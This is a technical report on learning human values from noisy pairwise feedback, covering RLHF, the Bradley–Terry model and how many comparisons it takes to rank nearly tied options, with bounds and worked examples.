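# Learning human values from noisy feedback when preferences are nearly tied

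## Learning what people value from noisy choices

Value learning means inferring what a person or group values from their behaviour or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Developers use it because nobody knows how to specify fully, in advance, what good behaviour would be for a system that answers open-ended questions or acts on people's behalf. People reveal something about their values through everyday choices, such as which route they take home, which book they finish, or which of two machine-written answers they tell a company they prefer. Each choice is only weak evidence, because people slip, tire, misread and change their minds, and an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell a preference from an accident.

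This noise does the most damage when a person values two options almost equally. Someone with a strong preference will choose the option they prefer nearly every time, but someone with a slight preference will choose it only a little more than half the time. Because that margin is so small, an AI system that learns from these choices may rank the two options wrongly or have no basis for ranking them.

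### Watching people and asking them

Researchers have approached value learning in two main ways. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from ordinary behaviour. Ng and Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. In standard reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function, which assigns each option a number for how good it is, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An inverse reinforcement learning system instead observes someone who already acts with a purpose and searches for a reward function that would explain their behaviour.

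People often make choices that serve their own values poorly. A man who walks past a cheap bakery to an expensive one may like the bread better there, or he may never have noticed the cheap one, and an observer would see the same walk either way. How much this matters depends on the aim. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitating people, which can at best match them, from the more ambitious aim of learning what humans care about well enough for a more capable system to serve it better than they do. An imitator can copy the man's walk even if it was a mistake, but an ambitious learner has to know whether it was one. That takes a good model of how people make mistakes, as the discussion below the essay explains.

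Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people questions instead of watching what they do. Annotators, the people who compare or rate an AI system's outputs to produce training data, see two answers to the same request and say which is better. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on RLHF, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers: they can tell which of two is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. The lecture's opening example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different AI system. Developers use preferences for requests like this because there is no answer key.

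Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF both treat a choice as a noisy sign of an underlying reward. Lambert finds it odd that inverse reinforcement learning hardly appears in RLHF practice, given how similar the concepts are. RLHF gives experimenters more control, because they pick the pairs and can show the same pair to many people. The drawback is that annotators judge answers to somebody else's question, usually for pay, and do not have to live with the result.

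### The steps of RLHF

Training begins with a language model that can already answer questions. The model produces two or more answers to each prompt, and an annotator compares them. Some developers ask for a graded judgement. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the data to pairs with one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer.

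The second step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting adjusts the network until the answers annotators chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Developers need this model because annotators can compare only a small sample of the possible pairs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says the model must generalise to answers, prompts and people that are not in the data.

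In the third step the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one, so that the full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

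where r(x, y) is the learned reward of answer y to prompt x, π is the new model's distribution over answers, π_base is the original model's, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales.

That exponential can turn a small difference in learned reward into a large difference in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their learned rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 1, the higher-scoring answer gets 52.5% of their combined probability. With β = 30, it gets about 95%, whether the 0.1 reflected a real preference or noise in the data. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large once a developer optimises against it.

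### What human comparisons still do

Large developers now use written rules and AI feedback as well as human comparisons. In AI feedback, a model instead of an annotator judges which of two answers fits the rules better. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. It has used the technique since 2023 and says that its present use of a written constitution, at various stages of training, grew out of it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude.

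People still make some of the comparisons. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", while post-training as a whole aims at the values in the constitution. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models used chat-based RLHF data. But the company now lists three ingredients: documents aligned with the constitution, high-quality example conversations, and a varied set of training environments.

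Other companies' documents suggest the same. The November 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data, and Google (2026) kept the entry in a July summary of its training content. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's written rules as a target for training and evaluation, and adds that no single method teaches all the behaviour in them. Outsiders can say little more about proportions because industrial RLHF is closed, as Lambert remarks. They also cannot trace how written rules affect annotators' data and, through it, the finished model's behaviour.

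The statistics of noisy choice also apply to AI feedback. A model asked to compare two answers sometimes chooses inconsistently, so a developer who fits a reward model to its choices faces the same inference problem as one who uses human choices.

### Where the noise comes from

Some noise comes from slips, as when an annotator prefers the left-hand answer but clicks on the right. Some comes from limited attention, as when a person with a quota skims two long answers and judges them by their opening lines. Some answers are hard to judge because the annotator may lack the knowledge to tell a sound proof or sound medical advice from something merely plausible. Moods also change, so a joke that pleases someone in the morning can grate on them at the end of a shift. People also differ from one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful",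 which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

Standard practice treats all of this as one random term. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this assumes each person has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are reasonable where one answer is clearly better, but much less so for questions about harm, politics or values. Their older evidence includes Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people were asked the same political questions months apart and, on some issues, answered almost at random.

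The word "noise" also suggests random errors, such as slips of the finger, which cancel out in a large enough sample. The basic model of noisy choice leaves out systematic errors, such as a habit of favouring the first answer shown or the longer one. These errors repeatedly push choices in the same direction, so they do not average out.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices back to rewards, a learner needs a formula for how rewards produce choices. Nearly all reward modelling uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of choosing option A over option B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

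$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the rewards are equal.

In what economists call a random utility model, each time a person considers an option, they perceive its value as its true reward plus a random disturbance. They then choose the option that seems better at that moment. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail, the model gives exactly the logistic formula. Normally distributed disturbances give a curve of almost the same shape.

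The normal version came first. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed it in 1927 as a "law of comparative judgment", and in the same year he used paired comparisons to scale how serious students thought various crimes were, an early application to questions of value. Zermelo worked out the logistic version soon afterwards to rate chess players from tournament results. It is named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who arrived at it independently in a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the logistic version a different foundation. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available, and showed that each option must then have a positive weight, with choice probabilities proportional to the weights. Writing the weights as e^r gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

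Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)) to the total being minimized, where d is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. When annotators disagree about a pair, its total penalty is smallest when the predicted split matches the actual one. For example, if 525 out of 1,000 annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference for that pair alone is log(525/475), or about 0.1. With many options, each with its own reward, the fit matches every option's average predicted chance of winning to its average observed one, an identity that Halpern and colleagues trace back to Zermelo.

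A weak preference can therefore be measured if the vote split is recorded, but many developers don't record it. Halpern and colleagues note that prominent systems take the majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the minority votes as noise. Results of 525 to 475 and 880 to 120 then both enter the data as a win for A.

### Near-ties

Rewards have no natural unit, so it helps to measure them relative to the noise in a person's choices. The noise scale, s, measures how random those choices are, and a larger s brings every choice probability closer to one half. The reward gap between two options is the difference in their true rewards divided by s, Δ = (r_A − r_B)/s, and the chance of choosing A is the logistic function of Δ. (The formula above sets s to 1.) If a person becomes more careless and s doubles, every reward gap halves even though what they value hasn't changed. The probability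 gap, ε, is how far the chance of choosing the better option is from one half. Some papers use Δ for the probability gap instead.

Four cases show how quickly the signal fades:

| Reward gap Δ | Chance of choosing the better option | Probability gap ε | Δ/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last column is an approximation that holds when the gap is small. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero and is almost straight nearby, so ε ≈ Δ/4. The next term in the expansion is −Δ³/48, so the approximation is accurate to within a tenth at Δ = 1 but fails at Δ = 2. The choice of the logistic curve matters little here. Thurstone's normal curve has a different slope at zero, but it also makes the probability gap proportional to the reward gap when both are small. The proportionality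 would not hold if the curve were flat around zero, as it would be for people who cannot perceive small differences.

A near-tie is a pair of options whose reward gap is small compared with the noise in the answers, though there is no sharp cutoff. An annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as a weak preference that one can measure and defensibly train on, but they warn that people with no preference at all can produce the same percentages. Gaps of 0.1 and below are the hard cases.

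Language models produce many nearly tied pairs. Halpern and colleagues observe that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster, so that one substantive answer appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. Lambert illustrates how noisy preference data can be with a case in which ChatGPT offered a user two very similar answers side by side. Near-ties also arise between options with little in common, such as two jobs or two treatments that a person values about equally, and a mistaken ranking may matter more in those cases.

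In a thousand comparisons at a gap of 0.01, the better option wins 502 or 503 times on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction, so a thousand answers are too few to reliably detect a preference of that size. The calculation also assumes that the model of choice is right, that errors don't favor either option, and that the person has a preference. If any of those assumptions fails, even an unlimited number of answers might not be enough.

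## How many answers it takes to order two close options

In the simplest case, annotators who share the same values repeatedly compare one pair of options, A and B. Their answers are independent, and the learner ranks the option with more votes higher. In real data, answers often depend on one another, so estimates that assume independence usually understate how many answers are needed.

### Taking a majority vote

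Suppose A is better, so each answer favours A with probability 1/2 + ε. Score each answer for A as +1 and each answer for B as −1, and let S be the total after N answers. If a tie counts as a failure, the majority vote fails only when S is zero or less.

For any positive number λ, the quantity e^(−λS) is at least 1 whenever S ≤ 0, and it is never negative. The chance of a wrong majority therefore cannot exceed the average value of e^(−λS). Because the answers are independent, that average is a product of N identical factors:

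$$P(S\le 0)\;\le\;\left[\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)e^{-\lambda}+\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)e^{\lambda}\right]^{N}$$

Choosing λ = Δ/2 makes the bracket as small as it can be, which is √(1 − 4ε²). Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), it follows that

$$P(S\le 0)\;\le\;(1-4\varepsilon^2)^{N/2}\;\le\;e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

This is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. To bring the chance of error down to δ, it is enough to have

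$$N=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\;\approx\;\frac{8\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where the last step uses ε ≈ Δ/4 for small gaps. The bound is safe but loose. Treating the vote total as normally distributed gives a more realistic figure, which at 95% confidence is a little under half as large.

| Reward gap Δ | Bound, 95% confidence | Normal approximation, 95% | Bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
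| 1 | 28 | 10 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 240,000 | 110,000 | 370,000 |

(An exact calculation at Δ = 1 gives 11 answers.) If the gap is ten times smaller, a developer needs a hundred times as many answers. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. Because Δ is the difference in reward divided by the noise scale, halving the noise in each answer doubles Δ and cuts the number of answers needed to a quarter.

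LM Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Its January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026). By the bound, ordering a single pair with a gap of 0.01 would take all of these votes. Aiyer and Shao prove that if the users differ in their values and the aim is to rank options by average utility, the learner also needs repeated answers from the same person on the same task. The number of repeated answers needed grows as the logarithm of one over the gap in average utility.

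Annotation projects usually start from a budget rather than a target confidence level. With five votes per pair, the majority picks the better option about 88% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 0.1, the majority is right only about 55% of the time with five votes and about 69% with a hundred, compared with 52.5% for a single vote.

### Why no method escapes the square

To see how many fewer answers a cleverer rule than majority voting could need, suppose there are only two possibilities, that A is better by a gap of Δ or that B is better by the same gap. A vote for A is (1/2 + ε)/(1/2 − ε) times as probable in the first case as in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio is exactly e^Δ. On a logarithmic scale, each vote for A therefore adds Δ to the evidence that A is better, and each vote for B subtracts Δ.

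If A really is better, the average gain in evidence per answer is

$$\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\Delta-\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\Delta=2\varepsilon\Delta\;\approx\;8\varepsilon^2\;\approx\;\frac{\Delta^2}{2}$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses. It shrinks with the square of the gap because a smaller gap both weakens the evidence from each vote and brings the votes for A and B closer to cancelling out.

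Now take any method that errs with probability at most δ whichever option is better. Its final verdict is itself a piece of evidence, worth on average at least (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) on the same scale. A verdict cannot hold more evidence than the answers that produced it, so the average number of answers must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\;\ge\;\frac{(1-2\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{2\varepsilon\Delta}\;\approx\;\frac{2\,(1-2\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\Delta^2}$$

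At 95% confidence, this gives about 530 answers for a gap of 0.1 and 53,000 for a gap of 0.01. Majority voting needs roughly twice as many. A better rule can therefore reduce the number of answers by a constant factor, but the number still grows as 1/Δ² as the gap Δ shrinks.

The argument has two exceptions. A learner that already has good reason to think A is better need not be right whichever option is better. A learner may also have information from outside the pair, such as what the same people said about similar options.

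### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Some of the available saving comes from not fixing the number of answers in advance. In a sequential test, the learner checks the tally after every answer and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. For votes on one pair it reduces to a simple rule, which is to stop when either option leads by m votes. If the gap is Δ, the chance that the wrong option reaches that lead first is

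$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m\Delta}}$$

When the gap is 0.1, stopping once one option leads by 30 votes gives an error rate of 4.7%. This takes about 540 answers on average, which is close to the minimum of 530 and about half the 1,100 that a fixed-size vote needs. The average is lower than for a fixed-size vote because lopsided runs stop early, saving more answers than the long runs add.

However, the learner has to know the gap to choose m, and in value learning the gap is usually part of what it is trying to learn. Suppose a developer sets the lead at 30 because they expect a gap of 0.1, but the true gap is 0.01. The test still stops, after about 900 answers on average, but it picks the wrong option 43% of the time.

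Watching the tally and stopping at the first lead that would count as significant in a fixed-size test also fails. Even when two options are exactly tied, the lead will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √t, where t is the number of answers so far. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the lead between tied options repeatedly comes close to √(2t ln ln t) but eventually stays below any fixed multiple of it greater than 1. A stopping threshold that has to be safe for every possible gap must grow at least that fast.

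Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, use this law to explain the price of not knowing the gap. A real preference gives the tally a steady drift, so that the expected lead after t answers is about tΔ/2. The drift outgrows the wandering when

$$\frac{t\Delta}{2}=\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t},\qquad\text{or}\qquad t\approx\frac{8}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\ln\frac{4}{\Delta^2}$$

The double logarithm grows very slowly as the gap shrinks, from about 1.8 at a gap of 0.1 to 2.4 at a gap of 0.01. R. H. Farrell proved in 1964 that if a test must be reliable for every non-zero gap, the number of answers it needs has to include a factor of this kind as the gap tends to zero.

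The same factor appears in a more practical scheme. Suppose the learner tests first for a gap of 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on until an attempt gives a clear result. Each attempt needs about four times as many answers as the one before, so the last attempt uses most of them. But the error allowances for all the attempts have to add up to δ, so attempt k's share has to shrink as k grows, say in proportion to 1/k². That adds about 2 ln k to the ln(1/δ) in the number of answers needed. Since the successful attempt comes when k is near log₂(1/Δ), the added term grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/Δ.

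Chen and Li's *Open Problem* (2016) stresses that the term proportional to ln(1/δ)/Δ², which Mannor and Tsitsiklis established in 2004, holds for every individual case. Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026) explain in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* that the double logarithm does not. For any one gap, there is a test that avoids this factor at that gap and is still reliable at all others, but no single test avoids it at every gap.

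Not knowing the gap also requires more answers when the permitted error δ is very small. A test that knows the gap only has to rule out B leading by the same amount. A test that does not know it must also rule out B leading by a very small amount, and each answer gives only about 2ε² of evidence against that, a quarter of the 8ε² available when the gap is known. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, state the general rule that, as δ tends to zero, the average number of answers is at least ln(1/δ) divided by the evidence per answer against the alternative that is hardest to exclude. For a single pair this is about 8 ln(1/δ)/Δ², the same as the majority-vote bound. In that limit the sequential test no longer saves answers over a fixed-size vote, but it still doesn't require guessing the gap beforehand.

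### Putting many options in order

Developers seldom care about just one pair. In *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) asked how many comparisons a method needs to put n options in exactly the right order, with at most a δ chance of error. The method can use earlier answers to choose the next pair. They assume the answers are independent, there is one true order without ties, and the better option in any pair wins more than half the time. The method has no information about the gaps in advance and must keep its chance of error within δ whatever they are.

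Let ε_i be the probability gap between option i and whichever of its neighbours in the true order is harder to tell apart from it. Ren and colleagues prove that the average number of answers is at least a constant times

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\varepsilon_i^{2}}\left(\ln\frac{n}{\delta}+\ln\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon_i}\right)$$

In the paper, Δ is this probability gap, whereas this report uses ε for the probability gap and Δ for the reward gap. Putting reward gaps into the paper's formula by mistake gives a sum about sixteen times too small, because 1/ε² ≈ 16/Δ². The ln(n/δ) term appears because all n placements have to be right at once. It needs a mild condition, either that δ shrinks as the list grows or that the gaps are not too unequal. The double logarithm carries the same reservation as for a single pair.

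The proof begins with the bound for two options. Adding up that bound over all neighbouring pairs is not enough, because a method might order two options by comparing both with a third, and it is unclear how much that could help. Ren and colleagues therefore construct an easier problem. They divide the true order into pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, and tell the method everything except which member of each pair is better. They also keep the probabilities for comparisons between different pairs the same whichever member is better, so those comparisons carry no information. The method can then order each pair only by comparing its two members directly, which makes each pair a separate two-option problem. Pairing second with third, fourth with fifth and so on covers the remaining neighbours. Any method that ranks all the options can also solve this easier problem, so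 it needs at least as many comparisons as the two-option bound requires for these pairs together.

That construction does not fit the Bradley–Terry model, where swapping the rewards of two options would also change how each does against all the others. For Bradley–Terry, the proof assigns each option a coin whose chance of heads is proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward. Repeatedly picking one of two coins at random and tossing it, until one lands heads, reproduces a Bradley–Terry choice between the two options. A ranking method that needed few answers could therefore sort coins by their bias in few tosses, which another version of the two-option bound rules out. The resulting bound is the same sum with a different constant. When every option has a separate reward, knowing that the Bradley–Terry model holds does not change how the number of answers needed grows, though this may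 differ for a model that shares information between similar options. Showing people more than two options at a time and asking for the best reduces the number of answers by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

The requirement to succeed on every set of preferences affects how many answers a method needs. Ren and colleagues describe a method for three options that looks for the most one-sided pair and declares its winner the best of the three and its loser the worst. If the best option beats the worst almost always, and the middle option beats the worst slightly less often, this method finds the right order, and the number of answers it needs grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. On other sets of preferences, it gives the wrong order.

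A known method comes close to this lower bound. Ren and colleagues insert options one by one into a sorted list, using a binary search that tolerates noisy comparisons. Each attempt starts with a guess at the gap. If the guess is too large, the method will most likely either place the option correctly or report an inconclusive result and try again with a smaller guess. The number of comparisons matches the lower bound up to a constant factor whenever preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that an option beats one ranked far below it at least as reliably as it beats one ranked closer. The Bradley–Terry model has this property.

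### The closest neighbours dominate the cost

A few near-ties can account for almost all of the sum of 1/ε² because each ε is squared. If five options have rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3.1, the first three each contribute about 19 to the sum, while the last two contribute about 1,600 each. Around 98% of the total therefore comes from deciding which of the top two is better.

Whether the comparison between 3 and 3.1 is worth the money depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who wants the single best option has to pay for it, but one who only wants to know which two options are best does not, because both belong in the answer whatever their order. Goldberger and Rudi show that this holds in general for picking the best k out of n options. A method only has to avoid reversing the order of an option inside the top k and one outside it, so only k(n − k) pairs matter, and near-ties within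 either group do not affect the answer.

Adding options requires more answers because there are more options to place and, if the range of reward stays the same, they lie closer together. If n options are spread evenly over a range R, neighbours are about R/n apart, so 1/ε² is about 16n²/R², and summing this over all n options gives about 16n³/R². Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of answers therefore grows with the cube of the number of options. If the range is 2, so that the best option beats the worst 88% of the time, the sum is about 4,400 for 11 options spaced 0.2 apart and about four million for 101 options spaced 0.02 apart.

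Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, gave n³ log n as a worst case for exact ranking when the weights e^r, rather than the rewards r, are evenly spaced. The 2019 bound implies the stronger result that any arrangement of rewards within a fixed range needs at least order n³ answers, because squeezing one pair together adds more to the sum than spreading the others out can remove. Randomly scattered rewards need even more answers, because the closest pair is typically about R/n² apart and needs on the order of n⁴ answers by itself.

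The cubic growth depends on the rewards staying within a fixed range. In the 2019 simulations, each option beat the next by about 0.1 in probability regardless of the list's length, and the number of comparisons the insertion method needed grew only as n log n. Under Bradley–Terry, keeping that gap constant requires the rewards to cover a wider range as the list grows. A set of responses from one language model to one prompt, many of them near-copies of each other, looks more like the fixed-range case, where longer lists crowd the options closer together.

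### Accepting a tolerance

Much of this expense comes from insisting on the exact order. The alternative is to allow mistakes between options that are close anyway. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, accept an order if no option stands above another that would beat it with probability greater than 1/2 + τ. (They write ε for this tolerance.) Finding such an order takes at least on the order of

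$$\frac{n\log n}{\tau^2}$$

answers, and their method comes within a small factor of this. The smallest gap does not appear in the formula.

With 101 options spread over a reward range of 2, a tolerance of τ = 0.05 cuts the number of answers needed from about four million (the sum) to about 40,000 (n/τ²), ignoring logarithms and constants. But two options whose rewards differ by less than about 0.2 may then be ranked in either order, so an option may appear above one that belongs up to ten places higher.

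In 2018, Ren and colleagues found that the matching number of answers for the Bradley–Terry model is of order (n/τ²) ln(n/δ). The tolerance τ is now a difference between the weights e^r, scaled so that the largest is 1. They assume that the ratio between the largest and smallest weight stays below some constant, so even the worst option sometimes beats the best.

Tolerant ranking needs this few comparisons only if small gaps can't add up to a disproportionately large one. The usual assumption, alongside strong stochastic transitivity, is the stochastic triangle inequality. Under this inequality, if A is better than B and B is better than C, the probability gap between A and C is at most the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Without it, the first and last options in a sequence can differ greatly even if each is barely distinguishable from the next. *The Limits of Maxing,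 Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) gives a ranking method that needs on the order of n log n comparisons when both assumptions hold, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) proves that the number of comparisons grows with n² under strong stochastic transitivity alone.

The tolerance limits the number of answers per pair. The comparison routine in *Maximum Selection and Ranking* uses at most ln(2/δ)/(2τ²) answers and stops earlier if one option is clearly ahead. With a tolerance τ of 0.025 and an error probability δ of 5%, the limit is about 2,950 answers, but a pair with a reward gap of 2 will typically need fewer than 40. If a pair reaches the limit, the routine picks the option with more votes. When the probability gap is at least as large as the tolerance, the routine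 picks the better option with probability at least 1 − δ. When the gap is smaller, either option is acceptable.

To find only the best option, Falahatgar and colleagues run a knockout tournament, in which the winner of each repeated comparison advances to the next round. Later rounds have fewer pairs, so the method can collect more answers per pair while the total grows only in proportion to n, the number of options. To rank the whole list, one of their methods uses merge sort, which ranks each half and then merges the two. Merging can add a little error at every level, so the tolerance for each comparison has to be smaller than the final tolerance by a factor of about log n.

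A tolerance also lets a learner stop when two options are exactly tied. Falahatgar and colleagues point out that earlier methods for exact ranking, in which the number of comparisons depends on a lower limit on the gap, never finish if the gap for some pair is zero. The 2019 method excludes this case by assuming that one true order exists. A learner that does not know whether a person has any preference between two options cannot safely make that assumption, and without a tolerance it could keep asking about them indefinitely.

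Exact order still matters when a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Ren and colleagues give the example of predicting an election, where a few votes can change the winner. They also suggest running an exact method and a tolerant method side by side and using the result from whichever finishes first. If the gaps between options are large, the exact method finishes early and returns the true order. If some gaps are tiny, the tolerant method keeps the number of answers within a limit the developer has chosen.

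## Learning a reward function from many different pairs

With 10,000 human judgments, a developer could identify the better response in about nine pairs with a reward gap of 0.1, since each pair takes roughly 1,100 judgments for 95% confidence, or could collect one judgment on each of 10,000 different pairs. Real systems need the variety because a reward model has to score prompts and responses that are not in its training data.

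If annotators compare most pairs only once, a learner cannot take a majority vote on each pair. A reward model avoids this problem by using the same parameters to score every response, so one comparison changes the scores of many other responses, including some that annotators never compare. Pooling comparisons can let a learner order two close responses using pairs that are much easier to tell apart.

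### An example with two features

Suppose that reward depends only on an answer's accuracy and its brevity, each measured from 0 to 1:

$$r = 2\times\text{accuracy}+1\times\text{brevity}$$

The learner can measure both features but has to infer the two weights from comparisons. Rewards are in units of the noise scale.

Answers A and B are equally brief, and A is 0.05 more accurate. Their reward gap is 0.1, so a direct comparison takes about 1,100 votes. The learner could instead collect votes on two answers that are equally brief but a full point apart in accuracy. Their reward gap is 2, so annotators choose the more accurate one 88% of the time, and a majority of three votes is right 96% of the time. Once the votes establish that accuracy has a positive weight, it follows that A is better than B.

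Answers C and D are harder to order. C is 0.5 more accurate, but D is 0.9 briefer, so C leads by 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. To order them, the learner needs to know the ratio of the two weights precisely, not just that both are positive. If it divides its questions evenly between pairs one point apart in accuracy and pairs one point apart in brevity, it needs about 3,500 questions for 95% confidence. That is three times as many as it would need if it compared C with D directly, but it can reuse the results to order any other pair with a gap of about 0.15 or more at the same confidence.

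Pooling therefore saves the most feedback when the options are near-copies, and less when their differences are large but nearly cancel, as with two very different jobs. In both cases the learner relies on each feature having the same weight in every pair. If every option had its own reward, as in the lower bound of Ren and colleagues, answers about accuracy in one pair would give the learner no information about accuracy in another.

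### What the error depends on

In a general linear model, d features describe each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the weights that best fit n comparisons, and z_i the difference in features between the two answers in comparison i. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

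$$\sqrt{(\hat w-w)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat w-w)}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{g^{2}\,n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i z_i^{\top}$$

where C is a constant and g is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the model allows. (This form assumes that the comparisons vary in every direction that matters. The general version has an extra term.) The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that annotators compared.

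The number of answers needed to keep the error at a given level grows with the number of features, d, roughly in proportion when d is large. For language models, Zhu and colleagues take the features from a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, so there can be thousands. They add that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a surface of much lower dimension, so fewer may matter in practice. The bound is also weaker when gaps can be larger, because answers about very clear pairs give little information about the size of the gap. The slope g is 0.25 if all gaps are near zero and about 0.018 if they can reach 4.

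The matrix Σ records the coverage of the comparisons, meaning how much the compared answers differed in each feature and combination of features. For a new pair with feature difference z and reward gap Δ, the bound implies that the learned order is correct once

$$n\;>\;C^{2}\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{g^{2}}\cdot\frac{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}{\Delta^{2}}$$

The number of answers still grows with 1/Δ², but the last fraction also depends on z. With questions divided evenly as above, the fraction is 0.5 for A and B and 212 for C and D, even though both pairs have a gap of 0.1. Making two near-copies more alike shrinks z and Δ together, so the fraction stays the same.

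This analysis keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, whereas developers often adjust the whole network. For reward functions that are not linear in their parameters, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a bound with a term that does not shrink with more data. They left open whether a better bound is possible.

### When the learned order is correct

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the argument to other kinds of reward model. They start from the fact that a learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever the error in its learned gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.3 cannot reverse a pair whose true gap is 0.5, but it can reverse one whose true gap is 0.1.

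They define accuracy as the share of test pairs that the learned reward puts in the same order as the true reward. To bound it, choose any cutoff k. The model orders a pair correctly if the true gap is at least k and the error is smaller than k. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of k or more is at most the mean squared error divided by k². Therefore

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P\big(|\Delta|\ge k\big)-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{k^{2}}$$

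Suppose 80% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.025. At k = 0.5, the last term is 10%, so accuracy is at least 70%. Lowering k to 0.1 would include more of the close pairs in the first term, but the last term would rise to 250% and make the bound useless, so the guarantee comes from the clear pairs.

The mean squared error, in turn, is at most a constant times

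$$\frac{\text{complexity of the model class}}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the connectivity of the comparisons. The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and, for typical ones, shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the cutoff k without changing the last term of the accuracy bound then takes sixteen times as many answers, compared with four times under the linear bound. Some of that difference may come from a looser proof, since the result has to cover neural networks too.

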